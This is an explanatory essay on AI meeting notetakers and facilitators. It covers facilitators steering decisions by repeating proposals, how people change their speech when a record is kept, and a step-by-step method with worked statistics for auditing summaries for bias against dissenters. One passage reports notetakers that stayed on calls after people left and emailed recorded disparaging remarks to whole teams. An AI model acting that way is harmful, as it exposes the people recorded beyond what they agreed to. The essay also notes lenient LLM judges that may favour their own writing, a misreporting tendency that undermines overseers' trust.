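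The tasks had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether the counterarguments improved the decisions. People can also be happier with a worse choice. Organizations would benefit more from knowing whether juniors said things they would otherwise have withheld, and whether seniors changed their minds as a result. Lee and colleagues think the AI worked mostly by making the atmosphere more open, since participants described its effect on the outcomes as subtle. An AI that argues against the majority also can't supply facts that only a witness has. It could have asked Priya's group whether the cheapest supplier was reliable, but only someone who had been in the kitchen knew about the four mornings.

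### Steering by repetition

A facilitator that only summarizes can still influence the result through the proposals it repeats. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

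The second experiment compared two AI facilitators with no facilitator in 225 groups. One facilitator summarized the discussion, and the other asked questions when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Neither significantly increased agreement, perhaps because groups already agreed closely without help. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarizing facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the questioning one than with no facilitator.

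Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest an explanation. The facilitators often restated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. If someone casually suggests giving a charity 10% and the AI repeats that number in a recap, it becomes a starting point for the others. The same could happen to Elena's passing idea of a one-year deal with Tarn, which might even benefit the company.

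The precise figures make this evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis of individual charities in advance, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences will look significant by chance. The reported p-values below 0.001 make chance an unlikely explanation for the Global Fund for Women result, but the explanation of how the shift happened is based on reading transcripts. There is also no correct way to divide the money, so the groups with AI may have made better or worse choices.

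Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were spread about as unequally among members as before, and members wrote slightly fewer in total (14 per discussion instead of 15). They may have felt included because the AI acknowledged what they said, which has some value of its own. Still, an organization would learn little from a satisfaction survey about who influenced the decision.

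### AI-drafted agendas remain untested

No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of groups using AI-drafted agendas with those of groups using human-written ones. The facilitator experiments can't fill this gap, because the researchers fixed the options before discussion began. If a group is given three cities to choose from, for example, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a tool leaves out a fourth. Research on voting shows that the order of votes can change a result, but most office meetings don't vote on a series of options, and an item at the bottom of the agenda may get too little discussion simply because time runs out.

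Even the basic behavior of AI facilitators is unclear. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared 199 remarks by human project managers with what a small 2024 model wrote for the same moments. Whether the model or the humans strayed further from the preceding discussion depended on the measure used.

A useful experiment would give several teams the same record of an earlier meeting and vary one feature of the agenda at a time. To test the choice of items, only some teams would get "Check Tarn's delivery figures" on their agenda. To test order, some teams would see that item before the contract and others after it. To test wording, some would read "Decide whether to sign with Tarn" and others "Finalize the Tarn contract". The researchers could count how many teams looked at the figures before signing. They would also need agendas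 that people wrote from the same record for comparison, because a busy chair might well have chosen "Finalize" too.

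## How people speak when an AI keeps the record

People may speak differently when they know an AI notetaker is recording them. They may say less, to keep awkward remarks off the record, or choose their words so that the software writes them down. Marek might have kept quiet about the late deliveries if he had expected someone at Tarn to read the transcript one day. Tom might have meant his 12% for the summary as much as for his colleagues. No published study seems to have compared how the same teams talk with and without an AI notetaker, so the best evidence that people say less comes from a committee that met in the 1990s.

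### Reasons for saying less

In the survey behind Fellow's *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents said they change what they say when an AI notetaker is present. This figure is hard to interpret because Fellow, which sells a notetaker, doesn't report how many people answered or what they changed. The 84% could include people who only speak more clearly for the microphone. Most respondents worked in information technology or operations, where people have more reason than most to worry about data.

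Engineers were more relaxed in the *AutoMeet* study. The researchers asked whether they would agree to a recording made only to produce minutes, and 41 people gave an average answer of 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Asked for reasons against recording, twelve mentioned confidential data and only four mentioned harm to open discussion and creative ideas. But the question promised that the recording would be deleted after processing. Slack, by contrast, keeps data from paid accounts indefinitely unless an administrator changes the setting, as Barry notes in *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?*

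Some caution around AI notetakers is sensible. Fortune (2026) describes notetakers that stayed on a call after some employees had left, recorded the others' disparaging remarks, and emailed the transcript to the whole team. People may also want to protect what they know. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, workers may change how much they share with an AI if they realize that the information may later strengthen their employer's position.

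People can also censor themselves without deciding to. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher who logged their own speech for an AI communication aid noticed within two weeks that they were avoiding certain words and phrases. This is one person's diary, but a survey could easily miss this kind of change.

### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and members could expect the same for anything they said from then on.

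Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use this surprise to study disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked at the discussion more broadly. They compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it for the 19 members serving at the time. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, they debate interest rates and have to respond to the chair's proposal. The table shows the average member's change as a percentage of the earlier level.

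| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (borderline significance) | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −16% |
| Questions | −3% (not significant) | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Members spoke at greater length and used more figures, but in the policy debate they asked fewer questions and spoke up less often. This suggests they were reading prepared remarks instead of answering one another. However, the economy also changed over those eight years, and after 1993 the staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections.

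Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members within the same meetings, estimating how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Newcomers should care most about a published record, because outsiders don't yet know how good they are. In the economic discussion, the newcomer's use of numbers rose by an additional 48% of the earlier average, and the newcomer covered a wider range of topics. In the policy debate, the newcomer's statements fell by an additional 34% and questions by an additional 52%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, almost none of these differences appeared.

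The evidence on open disagreement is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member raised to estimate the member's probability of dissenting from the chair. That probability fell by about three percentage points more for newcomers than for veterans, but the average for all members didn't change detectably. For dissents that a researcher had identified by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Meade and Stasavage found less dissent after 1993, but they used a simpler before-and-after comparison. The drop in questions and statements is probably better evidence that the debate became less open.

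Newcomers nevertheless gained influence. The researchers measured this by how well the topics a member raised predicted what others discussed later, an imperfect measure because a colleague can take up a topic to reject the point. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefits of better preparation at least equaled the harm from conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

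Some of the disagreements may have moved outside the meeting, where Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate the embarrassing ones. By his figures, the governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington, cast about 5.5 dissenting votes a year from 1957 to 1993, but only four in total over the next 20 years. Dissents by the presidents of the regional banks fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. The chair's growing dominance could also explain why the governors dissented less. Private talks can't account for the changes in the transcripts, because the main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except the chair. But a notetaker would miss such talks. If Marek had told Priya in the corridor about the deliveries, even a perfect summary of the meeting would have left them out.

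### A published transcript and an internal summary

The committee's meetings had been taped for years before 1993, so members' behaviour changed because they expected outsiders to read the record, not because they were being recorded. This suggests that when an organization uses a notetaker, who receives the record and how long it is kept matter more than the recording itself.

The comparison with the Federal Reserve could overstate or understate the effect in an office. An internal summary should be less intimidating than a published transcript because it goes to fewer people, leaves out most of the wording and may not name anyone. But it arrives within minutes rather than after five years, its readers may include the person who sets the speaker's pay, and many tools also attach the full transcript.

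The gain in preparation is less likely to carry over to most office meetings, where people respond to whatever comes up. Committee members had staff, briefing papers and a scheduled turn to speak. A team could become more cautious without preparing any more than before.

The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting, and on the second, members read prepared statements of their positions. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. A company could similarly switch on its notetaker only for the decision. But unless somebody restated the arguments once it was on, the record would contain a decision without reasons, like the catering company's email.

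### Speaking for the summary

Some people may respond to an AI notetaker by trying to get their own points into the record. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that this will become common. They observe that colleagues treat an AI summary as impartial evidence of what happened. But what a language model keeps depends on how and when people say things as well as on how much those things matter. Someone who understands this can speak to the software instead of persuading colleagues, much as website owners write for search engines as well as readers. Evron and Schneier expect articulate people to gain an advantage over wise ones.

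Some evidence supports the second step. In the European Parliament debates, a speaker's place in the order affected how well some models represented the speech. Evron and Schneier also cite research in which phrasing affected how language models handled a text. But their examples are illustrative. They describe no actual meeting in which anyone tried this, and they don't estimate how much a speaker could gain. A better model could also remove much of the advantage before many people learned to exploit it.

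The closest evidence to direct observation is second-hand. Alex Dukhovny, an executive at a communications company, told Barry that workers are cautious at first and later learn to game the transcription. Barry's article includes no data on how many do so. Another executive told him that people end up "speaking for the record, as opposed to thinking out loud".

It is also unclear whether people would keep performing for the software. In a *Harvard Business Review* article excerpted in *How Intrusive AI Assessment Is Changing Team Dynamics In Organizations* (Low, 2024), Megan Reitz and John Higgins report that David Shim, head of the notetaker company Read AI, told them people can't do so for long. Reitz and Higgins disagree, because employees in their research readily learned what was expected of them in meetings and kept doing it.

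Speaking for the record can be legitimate. People asked minute-takers to note their objections long before AI, and a chair who restates a decision clearly improves the summary and helps the people in the room. The practice becomes a problem when it gives a remark more weight in the record than it deserves.

Evron and Schneier expect three defences: disapproval from colleagues, checks by the organization, and summarizers that are harder to influence. Their example of disapproval is the angry reaction when researchers secretly ran AI bots in a Reddit debating forum. But that was covert deception by outsiders, and colleagues may not notice that someone is speaking to the notetaker. Some of the technical defences could also harm minority views. Evron and Schneier suggest that a summarizer might weight remarks by the speaker's role and favour consensus over fervour. Weighting by role would count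 against a trainee who had noticed the late deliveries, and favouring consensus would count against Marek.

### How a record can help people with less power

An AI notetaker also frees junior staff from taking minutes, so they can join the discussion, and lets people who work part-time or on another shift find out what happened. But people who only read the notes can't object during the meeting. In Software Finder's survey, 43% of Gen Z workers had skipped a meeting and relied on AI notes, compared with 30% of millennials. The survey also found that 41% had missed important context that the tool failed to capture.

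Recording software can also show who does the talking. Reitz and Higgins repeat a story from Shim about an investor who learned from Read AI that he had spoken for 80% of a meeting meant for hearing someone else's pitch. Shim says the investor talked less afterwards.

Read AI published much broader data in January 2026. *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, by Hinds, analysed 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings that the company's software recorded over 60 days in more than 30 industries. The software measured speaking time and speed, questions, "non-inclusive" terms and "ghost mode", in which a participant is muted with the camera off. Hinds inferred people's gender from their first names and their rank from the job titles they gave.

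| Comparison, adjusted for group size | Result |
|---|---|
| Speaking time, managers and other staff | Managers 3% more |
| Speaking time, women and men | Women 9% more |
| Speaking time, people in the room and remote participants | People in the room over five times as much |
| Ghost mode, women and men | Women 19% more often |
| Non-inclusive terms per person per meeting | Women 1.7, men 2.2 |

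In an hour of talk among equal numbers of men and women, a 9% difference means the women speak for about 31 minutes and the men for about 29. Hinds suggests that people who know they are being recorded think more about how much they talk, and that this particularly helps women.

The study can't test that explanation because it has no comparison group of meetings without recording. Hinds compares the results with earlier research on other people in other settings, such as faculty meetings and scientific conferences. Companies that choose this software may already have had more balanced meetings, a possibility Hinds acknowledges when discussing managers. Read AI's press release, *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026), is less careful and presents AI as the cause. Read AI sells the tool, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

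The hybrid meetings are also a problem for the theory, because the software recorded them too and they were very unequal. Hinds suggests that people sitting together forget about the AI. That may be true, but if we take equal meetings as evidence that the AI works and unequal ones as evidence that people forgot about it, no result could count against the theory.

Speaking time is also a poor measure of candour. At the Federal Reserve, newcomers' questions and statements fell sharply, but their total words changed no differently from veterans', so a tool that measured only speaking time would have missed this drop. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) makes the related point that displays of speaking time sometimes make participation more balanced but still leave the same person to voice a risky point in public.

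People's impressions aren't a reliable guide to how they behave in meetings either. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host raised participants' ratings of their meetings but didn't improve their behavior. One participant who had been told they might be talking too much still felt they were being fair to everyone.

### Who gains

Senior people probably lose the least when an AI record makes people cautious. Most of the 20,000 employees whom Reitz and Higgins surveyed said they were most guarded in formal meetings, while leaders often feel most comfortable there. If juniors become even quieter, managers will face fewer objections but also hear about fewer problems. The experience of newcomers at the Federal Reserve suggests that juniors can benefit from a record when they have time to prepare and a guaranteed turn to speak. Speaking with the summary in mind could also help juniors,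 if the summary then credits them with ideas that a manager might otherwise claim.

Fluent speakers have an advantage when an AI keeps the record. *AnchorNote* (2026) tested a system that turned speech into notes everyone could see at once, and several participants felt pressure to finish an idea in their heads before saying it. People who think by talking might feel the same pressure when they expect a meeting summary, although it is less immediate. If people start phrasing their points for the summarizer, as Evron and Schneier predict, those who can produce a neat sentence on demand will also benefit. Speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, so even a well-chosen phrase may not reach the summary intact. Hesitant speakers may benefit more as readers, because the summary lets them review a fast discussion at their own pace.

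The host usually decides whether to record, and guests may not get a say. In the KEYT survey, 65% of the 167 people who had been in meetings with an AI notetaker said that nobody had consistently asked them first (Clawson, *AI Notetakers Are Sitting In on More Meetings Than You Think*, 2026). Guests with enough standing can refuse. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun to eject notetakers before meetings start, but a small supplier hoping for a contract may not dare to. Some tools don't appear on the call. Slack's assistant can listen through a user's own computer, and Barry warns that clients and colleagues may get no notice. The host can then speak with the summary in mind, while the guests speak as if there were no record.

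## How to audit a meeting summary for bias

A company can test its own notetaker by comparing the summaries with the transcripts of the same meetings. None of the published studies tested any particular company's notetaker.

### The procedure

1. Choose a sample of meetings in which people openly disagreed, such as those that ended in a split vote. Choose them before anyone reads the summaries. A sample drawn from complaints about bad summaries would make the tool look worse than it is.
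2. Have two people separately list the distinct claims in each transcript without seeing the summary, then agree on one list. If they had read the summary first, they might overlook the same points it does.
3. Mark each claim by speaker, by side and by kind (fact, objection, condition or proposal).
4. Have two people separately score each claim as kept, reworded, misattributed or missing.
5. Compare the share of claims kept for each side, and for other groups such as junior staff or people who joined remotely.
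6. Score a human-written summary of the same meetings in the same way.

The scorers need written rules. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) includes the full guidelines that two annotators used to check machine-written minutes, and most of them suit an audit. A claim is a single point, so "Sarah presented the budget and the team agreed to postpone the launch" counts as two claims. A summary that mentions only a budget increase doesn't capture the claim that the increase was 12%. Names, numbers and dates must match, a proposal doesn't count as a decision, and the summary must credit the right person. Annotators write a one-line reason for every score and don't discuss the items with each other.

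An audit should count a claim as "reworded" only if the new wording changes the claim's force, as when an objection becomes a concern. An accurate paraphrase should count as "kept". The next table applies these rules to the main claims in the supplier meeting and the email about it.

| Claim | Speaker | Side | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn is 12% cheaper | Tom | For | Fact | Kept |
| The company should sign for two years | Tom | For | Proposal | Kept |
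| Tarn was late on four of twenty mornings | Marek | Against | Fact | Missing |
| Lunch was late each time | Marek | Against | Fact | Missing |
| Marek opposes the contract | Marek | Against | Objection | Missing |
| Marek is right about the deliveries | Elena | Against | Fact | Missing |
| Somebody must check the figures before signing | Priya | Neither | Condition | Missing |

"They also discussed delivery times" is too vague to count as a mention of any of Marek's claims. Marking a side for each claim instead of each person means the auditors don't have to assign Elena, who partly agreed with both sides, to one of them. The transcript wrongly attributes Elena's remark to Marek, so the auditors should listen to the recording where they can.

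Before comparing the sides, the auditors should check how well the two scorers agree. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure because it allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the scorers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of each score at random. Suppose both mark 58% of claims as kept and the rest as not kept, and they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.58² + 0.42², or about 51%, so κ is about 0.8. Sood and colleagues' annotators reached κ values between 0.79 and 0.84, so people can apply such rules consistently.

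### A worked example

In an invented audit of ten meetings, the auditors list 200 claims by the majority and 50 by dissenters. The summaries keep 124 of the majority's claims (62%) and 20 of the dissenters' (40%), a gap of 22 percentage points. If every claim were independent of the others, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be

0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.22 ± 0.15

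or about 7 to 37 points. The small number of dissenting claims causes most of this uncertainty.

But claims from the same meeting aren't independent. If the summarizer drops the topic of late deliveries, it drops everything that Marek said about it at once. Five related claims from one meeting therefore carry less information than five claims from five meetings, and the formula gives too narrow an interval. A simple remedy is to calculate the gap for each meeting and treat the ten gaps as the data. These invented results add up to the same totals:

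| Meeting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claims kept, of 20 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Dissenting claims kept, of 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap in points | −10 | 60 | 5 | 55 | −5 | 30 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 25 |

The average is still 22 points. The standard deviation of the ten gaps is 25.2, so the interval is 22 ± 2.26 × 25.2/√10, or about 4 to 40 points. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten meetings.

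The effect can be much larger. Suppose the summaries had kept all five dissenting claims in four meetings and none in the other six, while keeping about 62% of the majority's claims every time. The totals would be the same, but the interval would run from about −15 to 59 points, and the auditors couldn't rule out that the tool treats both sides alike. Adding meetings narrows the interval more than listing more claims from each meeting. With 40 meetings that varied as much as those in the table, it would run from about 14 to 30 points.

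Real data also show that a score based on only a few meetings is imprecise. Sood and colleagues measured the share of facts in machine-written minutes that also appeared in human-written ones. One system scored 0.69 on 862 city council meetings, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.72. On the six academic meetings in their test, it scored 0.50, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.72.

### Comparing with a human summary

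A gap of 22 points doesn't prove that the AI is biased, because the dissenters may have gone into more detail, which any sensible summary would have cut. To check, the auditors can compare the AI's summaries with a person's summaries of the same meetings. If the person kept 110 of the majority's claims (55%) and 24 of the dissenters' (48%), the person's gap would be 7 points, 15 points smaller than the AI's. The auditors can calculate an interval for that difference from the ten meetings in the same way.

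The two summaries should be of similar length, because short summaries omit so much. The writer shouldn't see the AI's version or know that the audit is about dissent. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, found that existing human-written summaries of 300 meetings contained only 15.1% of the key facts, while GPT-5's contained 80.7%. Most of the human summaries were only about 100 words long, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a careful minute-taker with more space would keep. An audit should therefore compare the gap in coverage between sides in each summary, as well as total coverage.

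### Changing one thing at a time

The audit can show that summaries omit dissenting claims more often than other claims, but not why. To find a cause, the auditors can change one feature of a transcript or one of the tool's settings and see whether the summary changes.

| Test | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Run the tool several times on the same transcript | Random variation between summaries |
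| Swap two speakers' names throughout | The effect of the names, including the gender or ethnicity they suggest |
| Give a senior speaker's objection to a junior one, in the same words | The effect of rank, if the speakers' names are otherwise comparable |
| Move the exchange that contains the objection | The effect of its place in the meeting |
| Change the template | The effect of the instructions |

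Auditors should first run the tool several times on the same transcript, because an LLM can write a different summary each time. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* generated three summaries in every set-up for this reason, but an audit may need many more. Suppose the summaries keep the objection in nine of ten runs when the head of the kitchen makes it and in five of ten when a trainee does. Even if rank had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. Extra runs on one transcript show only how the tool handles that transcript, so auditors should repeat the test on several.

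Researchers have used name swaps in other fields. *HALF* (2025) describes a test with 683 pairs of news articles that differ only in whether the people in them are male or female. A fair model should be equally likely to mention the main character in both versions. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. Its main test changes both the patient's gender and first name. To separate the possible causes, other versions change only the gender, replace the name with another from the same gender and racial group, or remove both. If a control swap, such as Keisha to Aaliyah, changes the result as much as changing the gender does, the model may simply be sensitive to any change in the text.

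Swapping speakers is harder in a meeting transcript because people refer to one another and to their own jobs. If the auditors give Marek's words to a trainee, "I run the kitchen" no longer makes sense, but cutting it removes a reason to take the objection seriously. A cleaner test uses a remark that anyone could have made and changes only the job titles. Moving single turns causes similar problems, so the auditors should move the whole exchange and check that it still makes sense.

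Changing the template is the easiest test and perhaps the most useful. If adding a section headed "Objections and conditions" brings back the missing claims, the old template was a cause of the omission and the new section is a remedy. The summaries being compared should be the same length, because length alone can affect fairness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, asked GPT-3.5 for summaries of one, three and five sentences, and the one-sentence summaries were the least fair.

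A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found no difference in how often its models included men and women, and checked this result by running the same test on deliberately biased summarizers, where it clearly detected the bias. An auditor can do the same by instructing a model to leave out one person's objections and checking that the scorers notice the omission.

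Many notetakers accept only live audio, so an organization can't give them an edited transcript. It could ask the vendor to run the tests, or have volunteers read two versions of a script aloud. But speech recognition may make different errors with different readers, and then the test would no longer isolate what the summarizer does.

### Formal measures of fairness

Researchers who study summaries of opinions have turned the competing ideas of fairness into formulas. Zhang and colleagues compare each group's share of the summary, *q*ₖ, with a target share, *t*ₖ. For proportional fairness, the target is the group's share of the source. For equal fairness with *K* groups, it is 1/*K*. They then calculate two measures:

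- A summary is unfair if any group has *q*ₖ < 0.8*t*ₖ. The "binary unfair rate" is the share of summaries that fail this test. The threshold of 0.8 is adjustable.
- The "unfair error rate" is (1/*K*) Σ max(0, *t*ₖ − *q*ₖ), the average shortfall across groups.

In the worked example, dissenters made 50 of the 250 claims (20%) but account for 20 of the 144 that the summaries kept (13.9%). Treating the ten summaries as one gives these results:

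| Standard | Target for dissenters | Actual share ÷ target | Passes at 0.8? | Unfair error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20% | 0.69 | No | 3.1 points |
| Equal | 50% | 0.28 | No | 18.1 points |

The 0.8 test is strict, especially with many groups, because one poorly represented group is enough to fail it. In a news example from *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), sources split evenly between left, centre and right produced a summary that was 11% left, 33% centre and 56% right. The left's share was a third of its target, so the summary fails under both standards. Human-written summaries often fail the test too. When Zhang and colleagues checked summaries of Amazon reviews, one method of matching summaries to sources rated 95% of the human-written summaries unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. With another method, both rates were just over 90%.

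One measure of bias can also improve while another gets worse. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to the prompt, the rate of unfair summaries of tweets about an allergy drug fell from 51% to 47%, but the remaining unfairness was less evenly spread between men and women.

Proportional shares cause a problem when people repeat themselves. If four colleagues mention the 12% saving, a summary would have to repeat it to give them their full share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, therefore ask what share of each group's content the summary covers, so one sentence can represent several people. Their "Equal Coverage" measure is

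EC = (1/*K*) Σ |*c* − *c*ₖ|

where *c*ₖ is the coverage of group *k* and *c* is the coverage of everything. They estimate coverage with a language model that judges whether each source supports each sentence of the summary, but an auditor can use the share of claims kept. In the worked example, *c* is 57.6%, so EC is (4.4 + 17.6)/2, or 11 points. Zero would be perfectly equal. With two groups, EC always equals half the gap.

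EC doesn't show which group is ahead, so it can't distinguish a tool that always favours the majority from one that favours each side half the time. "Coverage Parity", from the same paper, keeps the plus and minus signs when averaging over all the summaries, so opposite errors cancel. EC averages 12.5 points when calculated separately for each of the ten meetings, and Coverage Parity is 11. The scores are close because the gap goes against the dissenters in seven of the ten meetings, and the two gaps in their favour are small. If the gaps had favoured each side equally, Coverage Parity would be zero, even though individual summaries would still leave out somebody's view.

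A third approach is to look at the worst-covered group, the one with the lowest *c*ₖ. Suppose the 50 dissenting claims consist of 25 facts, 15 objections and 10 conditions, and the summaries keep 14, 5 and 1 of them. Coverage is 56% for facts, 33% for objections and 10% for conditions, so conditions such as the check Priya asked for are the most likely to be left out. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a case in which an older, statistical method picked ten of 75 citizens' comments to represent them all and chose none about infrastructure and transit, the subject of 21% of the comments. Small groups can score low by chance, so the auditors should decide in advance which groups to compare and confirm a bad result on new meetings.

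For meetings, coverage is probably the best main measure, because a side gains nothing by repeating itself. But it counts every claim equally, so auditors should also check whether the claims the summary kept favour the same option as the full discussion did.

### When an LLM can do the scoring

Two people can score 250 claims by hand, but thousands would take too long. LLMs agree only weakly with people when rating a whole summary, but they do much better on narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary contains a particular claim. Zhou and colleagues asked seven models whether sentences in a summary matched key facts, then compared the answers with the majority verdict of three graduate students. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.958 out of 1. The students could consult LLMs in difficult cases, which may have raised that score a little.

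An LLM can evaluate notes better than ordinary annotators. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about notes on 522 customer-service cases. GPT-4o agreed with an expert auditor more often than the annotators did on almost every measure, and it worked about 15 times as fast.

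The main danger is that the LLM judge is too lenient. When Sood and colleagues' two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. Leniency hides bias even when it affects both sides equally. If a judge wrongly marks a fifth of all missing claims as covered, coverage in the worked example rises from 62% to 69.6% for the majority and from 40% to 52% for dissenters, so the gap shrinks from 22 points to 17.6. It could shrink further if summaries mention objections only vaguely and the judge counts them as covered.

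To check the judge, two people should score a sample of the same claims without seeing its answers. For each side, the sample should include equal numbers of claims that the judge accepted and rejected. Sood and colleagues explain that a random sample is misleading because their judge marked about 79% of the facts in the minutes as supported by the transcript, so someone who always answered "supported" would have agreed with it about as often. The auditors should then calculate the judge's error rates separately for each side. If the rates differ, people should score all the claims from the side with fewer claims, which has only 50 in the example.

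The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the summaries, since a model may rate its own writing more highly. Adding a second judge helps people find doubtful cases, because they can concentrate on the claims the judges disagree on. When Zhong and colleagues had two models score the accuracy of meeting summaries, their scores differed by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

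### Limits of an audit

People disagree about what a good summary should contain, and Ramnath and colleagues note that which details are necessary depends entirely on the user. Even experts differ about borderline cases. When pairs of researchers working with Zhou and colleagues judged whether facts that a model had first listed and then rejected were important, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.60. Auditors can instead judge the summary for a particular reader, as *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) does by giving its LLM judge a profile of that reader. For a decision record, the reader could be a manager who missed the meeting and has to approve the result. Before seeing the summary, the auditors should mark which claims that manager needs. They should then report results for those claims as well as for all claims.

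Privacy is also an obstacle, because the audit's spreadsheet lists who disagreed with whom and may be more sensitive than the transcript. The auditors can replace names with codes once they have finished scoring, keep the file away from managers and delete it afterwards. They should also ask participants for permission, although those who refuse may have the most to lose from a record of their dissent. If the auditors can't use the most sensitive meetings, they can't show how the tool summarizes them. Staged meetings avoid the privacy problem, but people reading a script interrupt and hesitate less than they would in a real argument.

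Many organizations delete recordings and transcripts quickly, often for good reasons. Once only the summary remains, nobody can measure what it left out. The organization therefore has to select meetings for the audit in advance and keep their transcripts a little longer. If it isn't allowed to keep them at all, two observers could list the claims people make during the meeting, though they would miss some.

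An audit can go out of date at any time, because a vendor may change the model or the prompt without telling customers. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 300 meetings and the same one-line instruction, GPT-4o's summaries contained 36.5% of the key facts and GPT-5's contained 80.7%. Higher coverage doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in coverage between sides, so a new model needs a new audit even if it is better overall. An organization can detect changes by keeping a few scripted recordings, running them through the tool every month and saving the summaries with the date. If the results change by more than they do between repeated runs on the same day, it is time to repeat the full audit.

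## How a machine-written record can be corrected or contested

Marek reads the email about Tarn the next morning and wants it changed. He has to work out what is wrong, find evidence, propose other wording, persuade someone with the authority to change it, and get the new version to everybody who read the old one. The transcript helps with the evidence, although it has "late for mornings" where he said "late four mornings". An audit showing that the notetaker often drops objections would support his complaint, but couldn't prove what happened at this meeting. The remaining steps depend on the organization's rules, and many companies have none for AI summaries.

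### Drafts, corrections and approval

In a formal body, the secretary's account of a meeting starts as a draft. *"Full and Accurate" Minutes* (Allen, 2019) describes this process in North Carolina cities and counties. The clerk usually sends the draft to members several days before the next meeting, and it becomes official only when the board approves it. A member who wants a major change should ask the board, because the board as a whole decides what its minutes include.

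Many US organizations follow *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of parliamentary procedure under which the chair asks for corrections to the minutes. If another member objects to a proposed correction, the group can debate it and vote on it as an amendment, as the journal *National Parliamentarian* explains. But Robert's Rules of Order's *Changes in 12th Ed* (2020) states that a group should never vote on approving the minutes themselves. The chair declares them approved once nobody has further corrections. A member who dislikes the minutes therefore can't just oppose them and, according to the how-to publisher Dummies, must offer a correction, which requires saying exactly what is wrong. Allen nevertheless recommends that local boards vote on approval, because their minutes can have legal consequences.

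Letting the group settle disputes is risky for someone in the minority, since three colleagues could outvote Marek on whether he objected. North Carolina's courts have limited this power. In a 1924 case that Allen describes, a railway company refused to pay a county tax that seemed to exceed a constitutional limit. The tax collector replied that the minutes had wrongly merged two separate taxes. The state's supreme court held that the county commissioners could correct inaccurate minutes to make them "speak the truth", but could not rewrite them if the board really had voted for an unlawful tax. In 1927 the court added that when a board is a party to a lawsuit over its minutes, the trial court can hear evidence about the meeting and order a correction.

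Members can also correct minutes after approving them. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Robert's Rules of Order, the secretary then leaves the original text unchanged and may add a note in the margin. Anyone who reads the minutes later can see that the group changed its account.

### What minutes leave out on purpose

Marek might be disappointed by proper minutes too. Robert's Rules treats minutes as a record of what a group did and calls it "improper" to summarize what members said. The North Carolina Supreme Court took a similar view in *Maready v. City of Winston-Salem* (1996), accepting minutes of two closed sessions that recorded only "discussion" because the board had taken no action. Members also can't use a correction to add what they wish somebody had said, according to the parliamentary-procedure site Civility.

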